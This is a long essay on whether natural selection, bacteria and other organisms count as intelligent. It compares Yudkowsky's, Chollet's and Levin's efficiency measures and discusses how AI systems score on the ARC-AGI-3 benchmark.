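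It is hard to credit the growing cell with much intelligence. Water poured into a maze also reaches the exit, because it stops advancing in the dead ends. The case for crediting the lineage is stronger, but only if chain-forming spread because it helped bacteria reach oxygen. The experiments show that it does help in the laboratory, but not that it evolved for this reason, and the wild strain 3610 did not form chains at the stage when strain 168 did. The researchers found three other branch-forming bacteria in the first soil they sampled, so branching is at least common in nature. But they do not know whether curved branches do better than straight ones. The curve may be a by-product of how the cell builds its wall, in which case neither the cell nor the lineage deserves credit for it.

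### The wasp that checks its burrow

If natural selection did favor the chains, it seems natural to call the bacterium's cleverness borrowed, because selection found the solution and the cell only carries it out. People often say the same about animal instinct, and their favorite example is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*.

*A New, Better BET* quotes a 1963 passage in which the engineer Dean Wooldridge describes a wasp that paralyzes a cricket to feed her young. She drags it to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold while she checks inside, then comes out and pulls it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and checks the burrow again. One wasp did this 40 times. The repetition makes behavior that had seemed thoughtful look like a program stuck in a loop. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish"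 for such behavior, and Daniel Dennett made the wasp famous among his fellow philosophers.

In 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published the observation in 1879. Fabre had also tried the trick on wasps from another colony, which took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Later experimenters also got mixed results, but the people who retold the story mostly left these out. Keijzer concluded that the wasps don't normally repeat the routine endlessly, and that the story survived because it fitted what people already believed about insects.

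Repeating the check may be sensible, because a burrow can collapse or acquire a parasite while the wasp is away. Few wasps ever have their crickets moved by a naturalist.

Keijzer's criticism weakens the wasp as an example of pure automatism, since Fabre's second group changed their routine after a few failures. It does not refute the idea of borrowed cleverness, because a wasp that learns to skip the inspection may still not know why stinging a cricket in a particular way keeps it fresh. But the criticism does mean that we have to change an animal's circumstances and watch what it does to find out how much of its cleverness is borrowed, and that the answer may vary even within a species.

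### Competence without comprehension

Dennett calls doing something well without understanding it "competence without comprehension". He credits Darwin and Turing with the same discovery, because Turing showed that a machine can do perfect arithmetic without knowing what a number is, and Darwin showed that a process with no understanding can produce an eye. In 1868 a critic, Robert MacKenzie, protested that Darwin had put "Absolute Ignorance" in place of "Absolute Wisdom" as the maker of living things. Dennett thinks MacKenzie described the theory correctly and was wrong only to find it absurd.

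On this account, a behavior can have a reason that nobody has ever thought of. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that it will get more food, but the chick does not know this, and neither did anything else until people worked it out. Similarly, a biologist can explain what a bacterium's chains are good for without supposing that the bacterium understands this.

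People often use Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" to dismiss microbes, but his own view gives them less support than they might expect. He thinks comprehension comes in degrees and consists of many competences working together, such as being able to say why a method works, notice when it will fail and adapt it to something else. On this view, it is not a separate ingredient that people have and bacteria lack. Tom Murphy, who is willing to call every living thing a genius, could therefore accept most of Dennett's account and disagree only about how much comprehension each organism has, but he can't infer that comprehension from the organism's competence.

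### How fast can natural selection work?

If the bacterium's cleverness comes from natural selection rather than the bacterium itself, perhaps we should call natural selection intelligent. Yudkowsky disagrees, and has tried to show "exactly how stupid" selection is.

Part of his case is that selection cannot plan. In *An Alien God* he gives the example of the human retina, whose light-sensitive cells sit behind the nerves that carry their signals. The nerves have to pass through the retina to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot. An engineer could turn the retina around, but no single mutation can, and an animal with a half-turned retina would be blind and leave few descendants, however good the finished eye might be. (The arrangement impairs vision less than it seems to, because some cells in the retina guide light through to the light-sensitive ones.) Nature as a whole has no single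 plan either, since selection makes foxes better at catching rabbits and rabbits better at escaping foxes.

The rest of the case is about speed. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives a standard formula for how long a helpful mutation takes to spread through a population of *N* individuals:

generations ≈ 2 ln(*N*)/*s*

Here *s* is the mutation's advantage, so *s* = 0.03 means that carriers have on average 1.03 times as many offspring as the others. The formula comes from the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, which starts at about 1 to *N* and is multiplied by 1 + *s* each generation. When only one individual still lacks the mutation, the ratio is about *N* to 1, so it has grown by a factor of *N*². That takes about ln(*N*²)/*s* generations, which equals 2 ln(*N*)/*s*. With 100,000 individuals and a 3% advantage, ln(*N*) is about 11.51, so the mutation takes about 2 × 11.51/0.03,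 or 768, generations to spread. Multiplying the population by five raises this only to about 875. With a 1% advantage in a population of a million, it takes about 2,763 generations.

Helpful mutations usually die out by chance before they spread. The probability that one spreads is about twice its advantage, or 6% for a 3% advantage. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million letters of DNA, a particular mutation turns up about once in a hundred generations. Since each occurrence has a 6% chance of spreading, the one that succeeds takes about 1,700 generations to arrive on average, and then hundreds more to spread.

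Mechanisms with interdependent parts evolve even more slowly. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals that already have mutation A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common. Yudkowsky notes that a programmer can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon and then post the code on the Internet for others to use, whereas foxes can't use a new venom that evolves in snakes.

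The arithmetic is right, but it counts less against microbes than against animals. At 25 years per generation, 768 human generations take about 19,000 years, while bacteria that divide every half hour get through as many in 16 days. The formula also describes only one mutation at a time. In a sexually reproducing species, many can spread at once because mating combines them in the same descendants. And bacteria do copy from other lineages. They pick up loose DNA from their surroundings and pass small rings of it to one another, even between species, which is one reason antibiotic resistance spreads so quickly.

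Readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised other objections. One pointed out that random changes are worth trying if each trial uses few enough resources. Another thought that a formula for the spread of a single gene should be compared with the workings of a single piece of a nervous system, such as one branch of a nerve cell, rather than a whole brain. That seems a fair warning against judging a whole system by its simple parts, since a brain's parts are also slow and lack knowledge. But the formula does describe one limit on the whole process, because natural selection has no quicker way to test whether a mutation is good than through the reproduction of its carriers.

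Yudkowsky argues that a human brain can be efficient even if the process that produced it was not. He compares this to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, whose programmers were not superhuman chess players. He is replying to people who say evolution must be efficient because it built human beings, which he thinks confuses a process with its product. If he is right, the brain isn't evidence that evolution is efficient, though his argument doesn't show that evolution is inefficient either. Speed matters so much to Yudkowsky because he defines intelligence partly by efficiency. Someone who judges only by results could accept every number above and still be impressed by evolution.

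### Can natural selection learn?

Yudkowsky's calculations take the supply of mutations as given. Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, argue that formal results linking evolution to learning theory could explain how evolution improves its own ability to evolve and how it produces such apparently intelligent designs. Watson, in *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, gives the example of an animal whose front and back legs vary separately. Becoming taller takes at least two mutations, and an animal with only one of them may be worse off than before. If past selection has linked the legs, a single mutation can lengthen all four. The mutation is still random, but the animal's development makes its effect more likely to be useful.

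Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in a simulation, described in *How evolution learns to generalise*. Their imaginary insects had four features, such as antennae and a tail, each either present or absent. A network of genes that affected one another's activity turned an embryo's starting pattern into an adult body. In each generation, the simulation made small random changes to the genes and kept them only if the adult came closer to the current target. Selection rewarded only three of the eight target bodies, switching from one to the next every 20,000 generations.

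After nine million generations, the researchers fed the network thousands of random embryos, with no further selection, and counted the bodies it produced. If the network had generalized rather than memorized, it would produce the five bodies that selection had not rewarded as well as the three that it had.

When the target changed every two generations, the network settled on a single compromise body that matched none of the three targets. When it changed only every four million generations, the network learned only the first. At rates in between, the network learned all three and occasionally produced three new bodies, but no rate gave all eight. Adding noise to the targets or penalizing strong connections between genes made the new bodies somewhat more common. The network produced all eight only when there was a penalty on every connection, however weak, which made it drop the links between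 features that had merely happened to occur together. If the penalty was too high, it learned nothing.

Selection favored only what helped at each step, so the simulation supports Watson's claim that a process without foresight can prepare a lineage for conditions it has never met. *Is evolution more intelligent than we thought?* (University of Southampton, 2016) quotes him as saying that natural selection can produce "significant features of intelligent problem-solving". In *Facilitated Variation* (2008), Parter, Kashtan and Alon had similarly found that simulated logic circuits and RNA molecules adapted quickly to new goals when the new goals recombined parts of old ones.

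That condition is also the main limitation. The five new insects only recombined features that selection had already rewarded. A child who had seen three of them could probably guess the rest, whereas selection took nine million generations. The researchers had also built the regularity into the targets and searched for the penalty on gene connections that worked best. Real cells do use energy to make the proteins that connect their genes, but nobody knows how often natural environments change this regularly.

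In the simulation, the lineage has the best claim to be the learner, because its gene network is what changed with experience. One might object that natural selection itself learned nothing, since the rule for keeping mutations stayed the same throughout. But the rule by which an artificial neural network learns usually stays the same too, and we still say that the network learns.

Other researchers accept the comparison with learning but draw different lessons from it. Livnat and Papadimitriou (2016), in *Evolution and Learning*, responded to Watson and Szathmáry by pointing to the role of mutation. Genes that work together can fuse into one, much as nerve cells that are active together strengthen their connections. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, disputes the lesson that simpler networks generalize better. In machine learning, very large networks often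 handle new data better than smaller ones, even when they have far more adjustable connections than they need to memorize their training data. Frank therefore predicts that yeast generalize more than bacteria, and animals and plants more than yeast. If so, bacteria would be among the poorer learners. Frank's article offers no new data, so the prediction still needs testing.

Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025) go further in *Evolution by natural induction*, arguing that some systems can adapt without any selection. A network can reorganize itself in a way equivalent to learning by association if its connections give way slightly under stress and something disturbs it now and then. If they are right, learning is much more widespread than most people suppose, and the fact that something learns is a weaker reason for calling it intelligent.

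### What selection can learn in a reasonable time

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asked which mechanisms selection can produce without needing an impossible number of organisms or generations. For example, a cell might have to switch on a protein under some combinations of conditions and not under others. Valiant treats the best possible response as a target rule and the cell's current response as a guess. Mutation changes the guess slightly, and selection depends only on how well the guess does overall, not on which individual cases it got wrong. Valiant counts a type of rule as evolvable if the resources needed to approximate it grow moderately with the number of conditions, say as the square of that number, instead of doubling with every condition added.

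Some rules pass this test. Suppose each condition is on half the time, independently of the others, and the best rule is "make the protein when conditions 1 and 4 are both on". A cell that always makes the protein is right 25% of the time. A mutation that restricts production to times when condition 1 is on raises this to 75%, and a second mutation that also requires condition 4 raises it to 100%. Each mutation improves accuracy enough for selection to favor it. Valiant proved that rules requiring every condition in some set to be on are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common.

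He also showed that another type is not. Suppose the best rule is "make the protein when an odd number of the conditions in a certain set are on". With 20 conditions there are about a million possible sets. If all combinations of conditions are equally common, any two different rules of this kind agree exactly half the time, so every wrong set does no better than chance. A cell that has 19 of the 20 conditions right does no better than one that has none right. Selection therefore can't favor partly correct rules, and each extra condition doubles the number of possible sets.

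A mathematics student could solve this problem easily, since each observed case gives one equation about which conditions belong to the set, and a little over 20 cases are usually enough to solve for all of them. The student can do this because they see the individual cases, while selection acts only on a total score. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) states the general result that the types of rule that can evolve in Valiant's sense are exactly those a learner could acquire by asking only how closely various guesses match the target.

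Valiant's result therefore partly supports both sides, because evolution in his model is a kind of learning, but a provably weaker kind than others. *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions*, by Vitaly Feldman, shows a limit to the positive result by proving that no single evolutionary procedure can find the "all of these are on" rules under every possible distribution of conditions.

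But organisms produced by selection may still be able to find a rule that selection cannot find in one stage. Valiant suggests that evolution proceeds through many stages, each of which happens to make the next target reachable. Some of these stages led to brains that can learn algebra. People can therefore solve the odd-number problem even though the process that produced them could not solve it directly, which is another reason to consider evolution and the organisms it produces separately.

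### Too simple to think of

Natural selection seems to be a limited learner, yet its results often surprise engineers. Malmesbury's 2025 essay *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* argues that we fail to think of evolved mechanisms because they are too simple for us, not too complicated. People tend to build machines from separate parts that each do one job, so that they can predict what the whole will do. An evolved mechanism can have fewer parts, each affecting several others, and the only practical way to learn what it does may be to let it run. Natural selection can produce such mechanisms without predicting what they will do, because every organism is a test run.

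For example, an engineer who wanted a bacterial colony to grow toward oxygen would probably give it a sensor, a signal and some means of steering. The bacterial chains need only cells that stay attached and stop growing when they can't breathe. The explanation is easy to follow afterwards, but few people would have predicted starfish from a list of the parts.

The small size of genomes seems to support the claim of simplicity. The *B. subtilis* genome has about 4.2 million letters of four kinds, so each letter takes 2 bits and the whole genome would fit in about one megabyte, less than many phone photographs. Commenters objected that the size of a genome can't be compared directly with the size of a computer program because the two are written in different languages. A one-word command can print a page because the computer already contains fonts and printer software. Likewise, a genome does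 nothing without a cell to read it, and the cell already contains thousands of kinds of working molecules.

Computer scientists have proved that the shortest description of something in one programming language can be longer than in another by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two. For a genome, though, the translator would have to simulate the chemistry of a living cell, and nobody knows how long such a program would be. Engineers also take the laws of physics as given, but they do not start with a working cell. The genome's size of a megabyte is therefore little help in judging whether a bacterium is simpler than a web browser. Malmesbury's argument does not need that figure, because a mechanism may be hard to invent, however long its description is, if nobody can foresee how its parts will interact.

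This also makes an ingenious mechanism weaker evidence of an ingenious source. A blind search may find a mechanism early on even if people would never have thought of it, just as counting may easily reach a number that is hard to guess.

### Is human thought trial and error too?

This assumes that the biochemist does something different. A commenter on *The Wonder of Evolution* denied it, writing that the brain "operates on evolutionary principles". The psychologist Donald Campbell had argued carefully for a similar view in 1960. He reasoned that anyone who discovers something truly new has gone beyond what they knew, and at that point cannot know which of their guesses is right. He called such guesses blind, meaning that the thinker does not produce them because they are correct. They need not be random or equally likely. The thinker then tests them and keeps the ones that work.

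Campbell knew that people use shortcuts, but he thought that these came from earlier trial and error and often involved more of it. A ship with radar can find rocks without hitting them, but the radar still searches by trial and error, because it sends its beam in every direction rather than aiming at rocks already located. The beam's search replaces the ship's, and Campbell thought that eyesight and imagination do much the same for us.

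The philosopher Karl Popper held a related view of science, in which scientists make bold guesses and try to refute them. He wrote that there is only one step from the amoeba to Einstein. Both proceed by trial and error, but an amoeba may die of a mistake, while Einstein looks for his own mistakes.

If this is right, we cannot deny that evolution is intelligent merely because it works by trial and error, since we would then have to deny that we are intelligent too. But the student with the 20 conditions is a difficulty for Campbell, because solving equations does not mean trying sets until one works. Campbell could answer that mathematicians found the method by trial and error centuries ago. Perhaps they did, but that describes the method's history, not what the student is doing now. If every method counts as trial and error because of its origins, the term no longer distinguishes someone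 who opens 1,024 boxes in random order from someone who finds the prize with ten well-chosen questions.

Research on chess suggests that people fall somewhere in between. In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. Grandmasters considered better moves than weaker players did, without looking much further ahead or at many more moves. Their experience had changed which possibilities came to mind. Similarly, in Kouvaris and colleagues' simulation, past selection changed which bodies the gene networks were likely to produce. But a grandmaster can reject a bad move before playing it, while natural selection can act on a body only after it exists.

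### Dennett's ladder

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett arranged creatures by how they test possibilities. His Darwinian creatures are born with fixed responses, and those with bad ones die or leave fewer offspring. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out different actions during their lives and repeat the ones that bring rewards. They can learn from a mistake only if it doesn't kill them. Popperian creatures test an action in an inner model of the world before taking it, which, in Popper's phrase, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".

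Gregorian creatures, chiefly people, improve their models with tools that others have made. Dennett named them after the psychologist Richard Gregory, who held that a well-designed tool both requires intelligence and gives it to the user. A person with a pair of scissors can cut neatly without having invented scissors. Words and equations are tools too, and the student with the 20 conditions uses one. Gregorian creatures therefore also borrow a great deal of cleverness.

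The ladder suggests that the biochemist differs from natural selection by trying things in a model instead of in the world. This would explain several contrasts in Yudkowsky's case. Someone redesigning a retina on paper can go through any number of intermediate designs that would not work, because nobody has to see with them. Thought experiments can also take seconds, and a failed one harms nobody.

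But trying things in a model can't be the whole difference. The program that discovered a robot could walk on its elbows did that too, since it tested every gait in a simulator, yet it searched by trial and error and used the simulator only to find gaits. Its programmers had built the simulator, and the program could not have detected an error in the simulated gravity. Some animals may be in a similar position. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, review experiments on *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders and can plan a detour to its prey before setting out. They conclude that it relies on internal representations, which would make it Popperian, but also that the abilities involved are innate. If so, natural selection supplied much of the spider's ability to model its surroundings, just as the programmers supplied the simulator.

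People inherit some of their models, but they also build new ones for subjects their ancestors never had to think about, such as enzymes, and correct them when an experiment contradicts them. The gait program doesn't do this, and no one has shown that *Portia* does. This ability is a better candidate for what distinguishes the biochemist from the bacterium than simply using a model or avoiding trial and error.

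Biochemists also know that their models can fail, which is why Frances Arnold relied on random mutation to alter subtilisin even though she understood enzymes far better than any microbe does.

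## Efficiency as the criterion

Arnold's group and natural selection both relied on random mutation, but the group needed far fewer trials. Someone who thinks this makes the group more intelligent than natural selection is probably using the *efficiency criterion*, which defines intelligence as how much a system achieves relative to the trials, time, data or energy it uses.

People who accept the criterion still have to say how to measure achievement and which resources to count. Yudkowsky and Chollet have each proposed an answer, and the biologist Michael Levin and his co-author Robert Chis-Ciure have proposed a third.

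### Optimization power

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) first measures only what a system achieves. We rank all the possible outcomes by the system's preferences, find the fraction that are at least as good as the one it brought about, and convert that fraction into bits. If only one outcome in a million is at least as good, the system has exerted about 20 bits of *optimization power*.

Suppose a van driver has eight deliveries to make, which allows 40,320 possible orders. If only 40 of these give a route as short as the driver's or shorter, the driver's choice is in the top 1 in 1,008, which is about 10 bits. Finding the single shortest route would count as 15.3 bits.

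Outside such simple cases, we first have to decide which possibilities to count. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Hardly any arrangements of those atoms would make a car, so the Corolla represents an enormous amount of optimization. It represents much less if we compare it only with other arrangements that make a working vehicle, because some of those would be faster, safer and more economical.

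We also have to know what the system prefers. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated these ideas with Yudkowsky, warned that any behavior could be interpreted as the pursuit of some preference. If we said that a lottery preferred exactly the numbers that came up, we would have to call it a brilliant optimizer. Yudkowsky answered that we should attribute a preference to a system only when doing so helps us predict what it will do. For example, attributing a preference for winning to Deep Blue helps its opponent predict that it will win, even if the opponent can't predict its moves. By this test, we can reasonably attribute to a bacterium a preference for surviving and multiplying.

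If intelligence were measured by optimization power alone, natural selection would look extremely intelligent, because it produced butterflies, which are extremely improbable arrangements of matter. Yudkowsky therefore divides optimization power by the resources used. One of his readers also argued for counting resources because, if they don't matter, the best method is usually to try every possibility. Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", also requires breadth across domains.

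### Hanson's objection

Hanson replied that simply dividing by resources "makes little sense". In the delivery van example, it would rate a driver who guesses as far more intelligent than drivers who search for a good order. A driver who spends an hour finding the shortest order gets 15.3 bits, or about a quarter of a bit per minute. One who settles for a 10-bit order after five minutes gets 2 bits per minute. One who picks an order at random in one second will land in the better half of the list half the time, which is worth at least 1 bit, or 60 bits per minute.

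Hanson suggested using a production function, which describes how output depends on each input. An economist studying a farm asks how much more wheat another worker or another acre would produce, rather than dividing the wheat by "resources". Similarly, we could ask how much a system's solutions improve with more time or more memory. Hanson admitted that this would be hard to do for arbitrary systems and tasks, and that it would be hard to say which of a system's features are its intelligence and which are inputs.

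Yudkowsky's reply, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, concedes that division is "a very naive method". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the two need not be equally well designed. But he doubts that economics can supply a better measure. Economists can compare an hour of labor with a ton of steel because both have market prices, which only reflect what somebody thought they were worth, but nobody has set a rate for exchanging memory for time in an arbitrary mind.

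Yudkowsky concludes that he may have to settle for a *partial order*, a ranking in which some pairs can be ordered and others cannot. If one driver finds a shorter route than another in less time, using the same map, the first driver has done better. If the shorter route took longer to find, we can't rank the drivers until we decide how much the extra time matters. Yudkowsky still thinks that natural selection ranks below people. He imagines giving human engineers 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments, and expects their products to be overwhelmingly superior to biology. He is probably right, but his comparison starts with engineers who already exist, whereas natural selection had to start without any.

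Some of his readers doubted that efficiency belonged in the definition. One argued that it can be part of the goal instead. If the driver's goal is to find a short route within five minutes, a driver who takes an hour has failed, and we don't need to divide by the time taken. This works well when the goal includes a deadline or a budget, but nobody set natural selection a deadline, so its slowness would not count against it. Another reader pointed out that something is a resource only if we could have used it for something else. Failed mutants cost a breeder money that could have been spent on other animals, but it is not obvious who loses anything when mutants fail in the wild.

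Another complaint was that "intelligent" in ordinary English refers to power rather than efficiency. If a supercomputer thought like a third grader, and a phone thought like a second grader using a thousandth of the resources, most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent.

A reader named Toby objected that the measure of achievement can score an easy task above a hard one. For example, two tasks might both require writing ten million binary digits. In one, all the digits must be the same. A few lines of code can do this, but success scores 9,999,999 bits because only two sequences qualify, all ones and all zeros. In the other, the digits must form a music file that sounds nice. Writing music is hard, but success scores fewer bits because vastly more sequences qualify.

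Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy because we see the solution at once, but that it would be the harder of the two for a searcher who could only submit whole sequences and be told "right" or "wrong". This is true, but it means that the number of bits does not measure how hard a problem is for a particular system. That depends on what the system already knows and what it can learn from a failed attempt.

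### Amoebas and flatworms against chance

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, avoid dividing bits by resources. They compare what an organism spends on a problem with what a blind searcher would spend on the same problem:

*K* = log₁₀(cost of blind search / cost to the organism)

A *K* of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and each additional unit means it does ten times better. Effort can be measured in seconds, energy or anything else, as long as the measure is the same for the organism and the blind searcher. Both must also have the same moves available and face the same physical limits. Chis-Ciure and Levin hope that *K* can put amoebas, flatworms and brains on one scale without assuming that only brains are intelligent. Their critics dispute this.

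Their first case is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba that crawls toward a chemical signal. They suppose it has to cover 100 micrometers, about ten times its own length. An amoeba crawling at random keeps doubling back, so the time it needs grows with the square of the distance. They estimate that it would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, based on measurements of how fast such cells wander. An amoeba following the signal takes about 100 seconds by their figures, so it is 150 to 200 times as efficient, and *K* is about 2.2 to 2.3.

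They point out that another common formula for random movement would halve the blind searcher's time, which would lower *K* only slightly, to about 1.9 or 2. Some of their other choices matter more. They describe the cell as pushing out an extension about 3 micrometers long roughly every 15 seconds. If it advanced one extension at a time, it would need about 500 seconds to cover the distance, and its advantage over the blind searcher would fall to between 30 and 40 times.

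The cell's advantage also grows with distance. If the food is ten times farther away, random crawling takes a hundred times as long, but crawling straight toward it takes only ten times as long. The advantage is then a factor of 1,500 to 2,000, and *K* has risen by 1. As long as the signal remains strong enough to follow, the same behavior appears more intelligent the farther the cell has to go.

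The second case is the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, which can regrow its head. Barium chloride, a poison that interferes with the electrical activity of cells, destroyed the heads of about 83% of worms within 72 hours. The worms stayed in the poison and by day 37 had grown new heads that could tolerate it. Worms lost this tolerance after 30 days in fresh water, so they had not changed genetically. About 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 annotated gene sequences differed in activity between the new heads and ordinary ones.

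To estimate how long a blind search would take, Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that the worm had to change the activity of exactly ten of those 2,700 genes together. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. A headless fragment has about 100,000 stem cells, which divide about every 30 hours. If each cell tried one new combination per division, trying them all would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years, more than ten billion times the age of the universe. The worm took 37 days, so *K* is about 21. Their claim that simple organisms search up to a sextillion (10²¹) times as efficiently as chance comes from this calculation.

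They call this estimate extremely conservative because it gives the blind searcher a list of the 2,700 genes that turned out to respond. That is a real concession, but the result depends far more on the number ten, which they simply suppose. Repeating their calculation with other assumptions gives very different answers:

| Genes that must change together | Time for the blind search | *K* |
|---|---|---|
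| 2 out of 2,700 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 3 out of 2,700 | 112 years | 3 |
| 10 out of 2,700 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21 |
| 10 out of 138,026 | about 2 × 10³⁷ years | 38 |

If two genes were enough, the worm would have done hardly better than chance. The calculation also assumes that nine correct changes are no better than none. If each change helped a little by itself, the stem cells could try all 2,700 single changes in one 30-hour round and keep the useful ones. Ashby found this same difference between problems whose parts can be solved separately and those whose parts can't. Much of the worm's 37 days must also have gone into growing a head, which the blind searcher's time doesn't include.

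The experiment is still remarkable, because the worms adapted to a poison that flatworms probably rarely encounter, and no observer would think they were trying gene combinations at random. But it does not show whether they did better than chance by a factor of ten or a sextillion.

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that *K* makes sense only relative to a particular search space. A random walk through a small piece of brain, for example, could move through the strengths of its connections, the firing rates of its cells or whole sequences of firing, and each choice would give a different *K*. They count it as a virtue of the measure that researchers have to state such choices openly, and it is one, because it lets anyone recalculate the flatworm's score. But the dependence on the search space makes comparisons between different problems very hard to interpret. A person who dials a friend's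 ten-digit phone number from memory succeeds on the first attempt, while random dialing would take about ten billion attempts. That gives a *K* of 10, far above the amoeba's and far below the flatworm's, mostly because of the number of possibilities in each problem.

Comparing two systems on the same problem avoids this difficulty, but then the blind searcher's resource use cancels out, and the difference in *K* depends only on which system used fewer resources. *K* is most useful for testing whether an organism does better than chance. Even then, *K* alone can't exclude a pebble, which sinks to the bottom of a pond much faster than it would get there by moving at random. Chis-Ciure and Levin can exclude it by requiring a system to reach its goal despite unforeseen obstacles, but that requirement is not part of the formula for *K*.

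### Chollet's definition

*K* includes what the worm spent in 37 days and nothing that its ancestors spent. Chollet's definition, from his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, deals with the past directly. He argued that skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula is:

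intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the share of the solution the system starts with. If the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long and the system starts with 900 of those bits, its priors for that task are 0.9. *Experience* is the relevant information the system picks up while learning. *Generalization difficulty* is how far the task goes beyond the situations in which the system learned.

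Suppose two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game. One has played similar games for years and practices this one for 100 hours. The other has never played anything like it and practices for 10 hours. On this evidence, Chollet would call the second person more intelligent.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for real tasks, because there is no general way to find the shortest program that solves a problem. As a practical substitute, Chollet created a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry, which people have from early childhood. Each puzzle has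 its own rule, so that practice on others should help as little as possible. This design is meant to make everyone's priors roughly equal, which is easier than measuring them.

### People and AI on ARC-AGI-3

The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. When the test came out in March 2026, Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

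Those two percentages measure different things. According to The Decoder, an AI's score for each level is calculated by dividing the human number of actions by the AI's and squaring the result. The human number comes from the second-best of ten people. If that person needed 10 actions and an AI completes the level in 100, the AI scores 1%. A person who took 20 actions would score 25%. So the AI systems may have solved a larger share of the levels than their scores, and most people would score well below 100%.

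AI systems improved very quickly, and the best now learn these games in fewer actions than most people do. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* puts the average reduction in actions at 51.7% per level. In the results announced on December 4, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

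Part of that success depends on the software that connects a model to the game. The 99.9% and the 100% came from a setup that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. In the standard setup, which keeps only what the model records in notes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% in a setup that discarded its reasoning after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI got 38.3% from the same model by keeping the reasoning and summarizing older material. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings of this kind as fair, but not software built to solve the test. That seems reasonable, since few people would think it fair to have their own intelligence tested in a way that made them forget their reasoning after every move.

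The score also depends on which resource we count. ARC-AGI-3 counts a model's actions but does not count how much it thinks between them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also plots cost beside performance and describes true intelligence as solving problems with minimal resources. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra did better on both measures when testers raised its reasoning effort from medium to maximum. Its score rose from 38.6% to 62.7%, and its cost fell from $48,090 to $26,098 because it needed fewer moves.

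Efficiency and score can also rank systems in opposite orders. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot, a program that solves ARC puzzles by evolutionary search, without a neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, at $0.000035 per puzzle. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on a private set at $0.20 per puzzle. Measured by score per dollar, AlexNot is more than 3,000 times as intelligent as a system that solved nearly twice the share of its puzzles. Case and Danger don't make this claim, but the calculation shows that Hanson's objection applies to real systems as well as to van drivers who guess.

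Counting actions or dollars leaves out what happened before the test. Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that training on similar puzzles may explain part of its improvement, though ARC Prize credits better reasoning. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of one game with familiar mechanics before making any moves, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. If Opus 5 did train on similar games, that training was experience in Chollet's sense, and the score omits it, along with any hours the human players had spent on video games.

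### The compiler's two million hours

*Prior search* is the set of trials that evolution, engineers or training carried out before a performer meets a problem. An invented case shows how much it matters. A programmer takes 4 hours to tune a loop so that it runs fast. A compiler does the job equally well in 1 second, but people spent 2,000,000 hours building the compiler.

If we count only the time spent on the loop, the compiler is 14,400 times as efficient. If we count the building as well and there is only one loop, the programmer is 500,000 times as efficient. We could also share the building time among all the loops that the compiler ever tunes:

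| Loops tuned | Compiler's time per loop | Programmer's time per loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000,000 hours | 4 hours |
| 1,000 | 2,000 hours | 4 hours |
| 500,000 | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 8 seconds | 4 hours |

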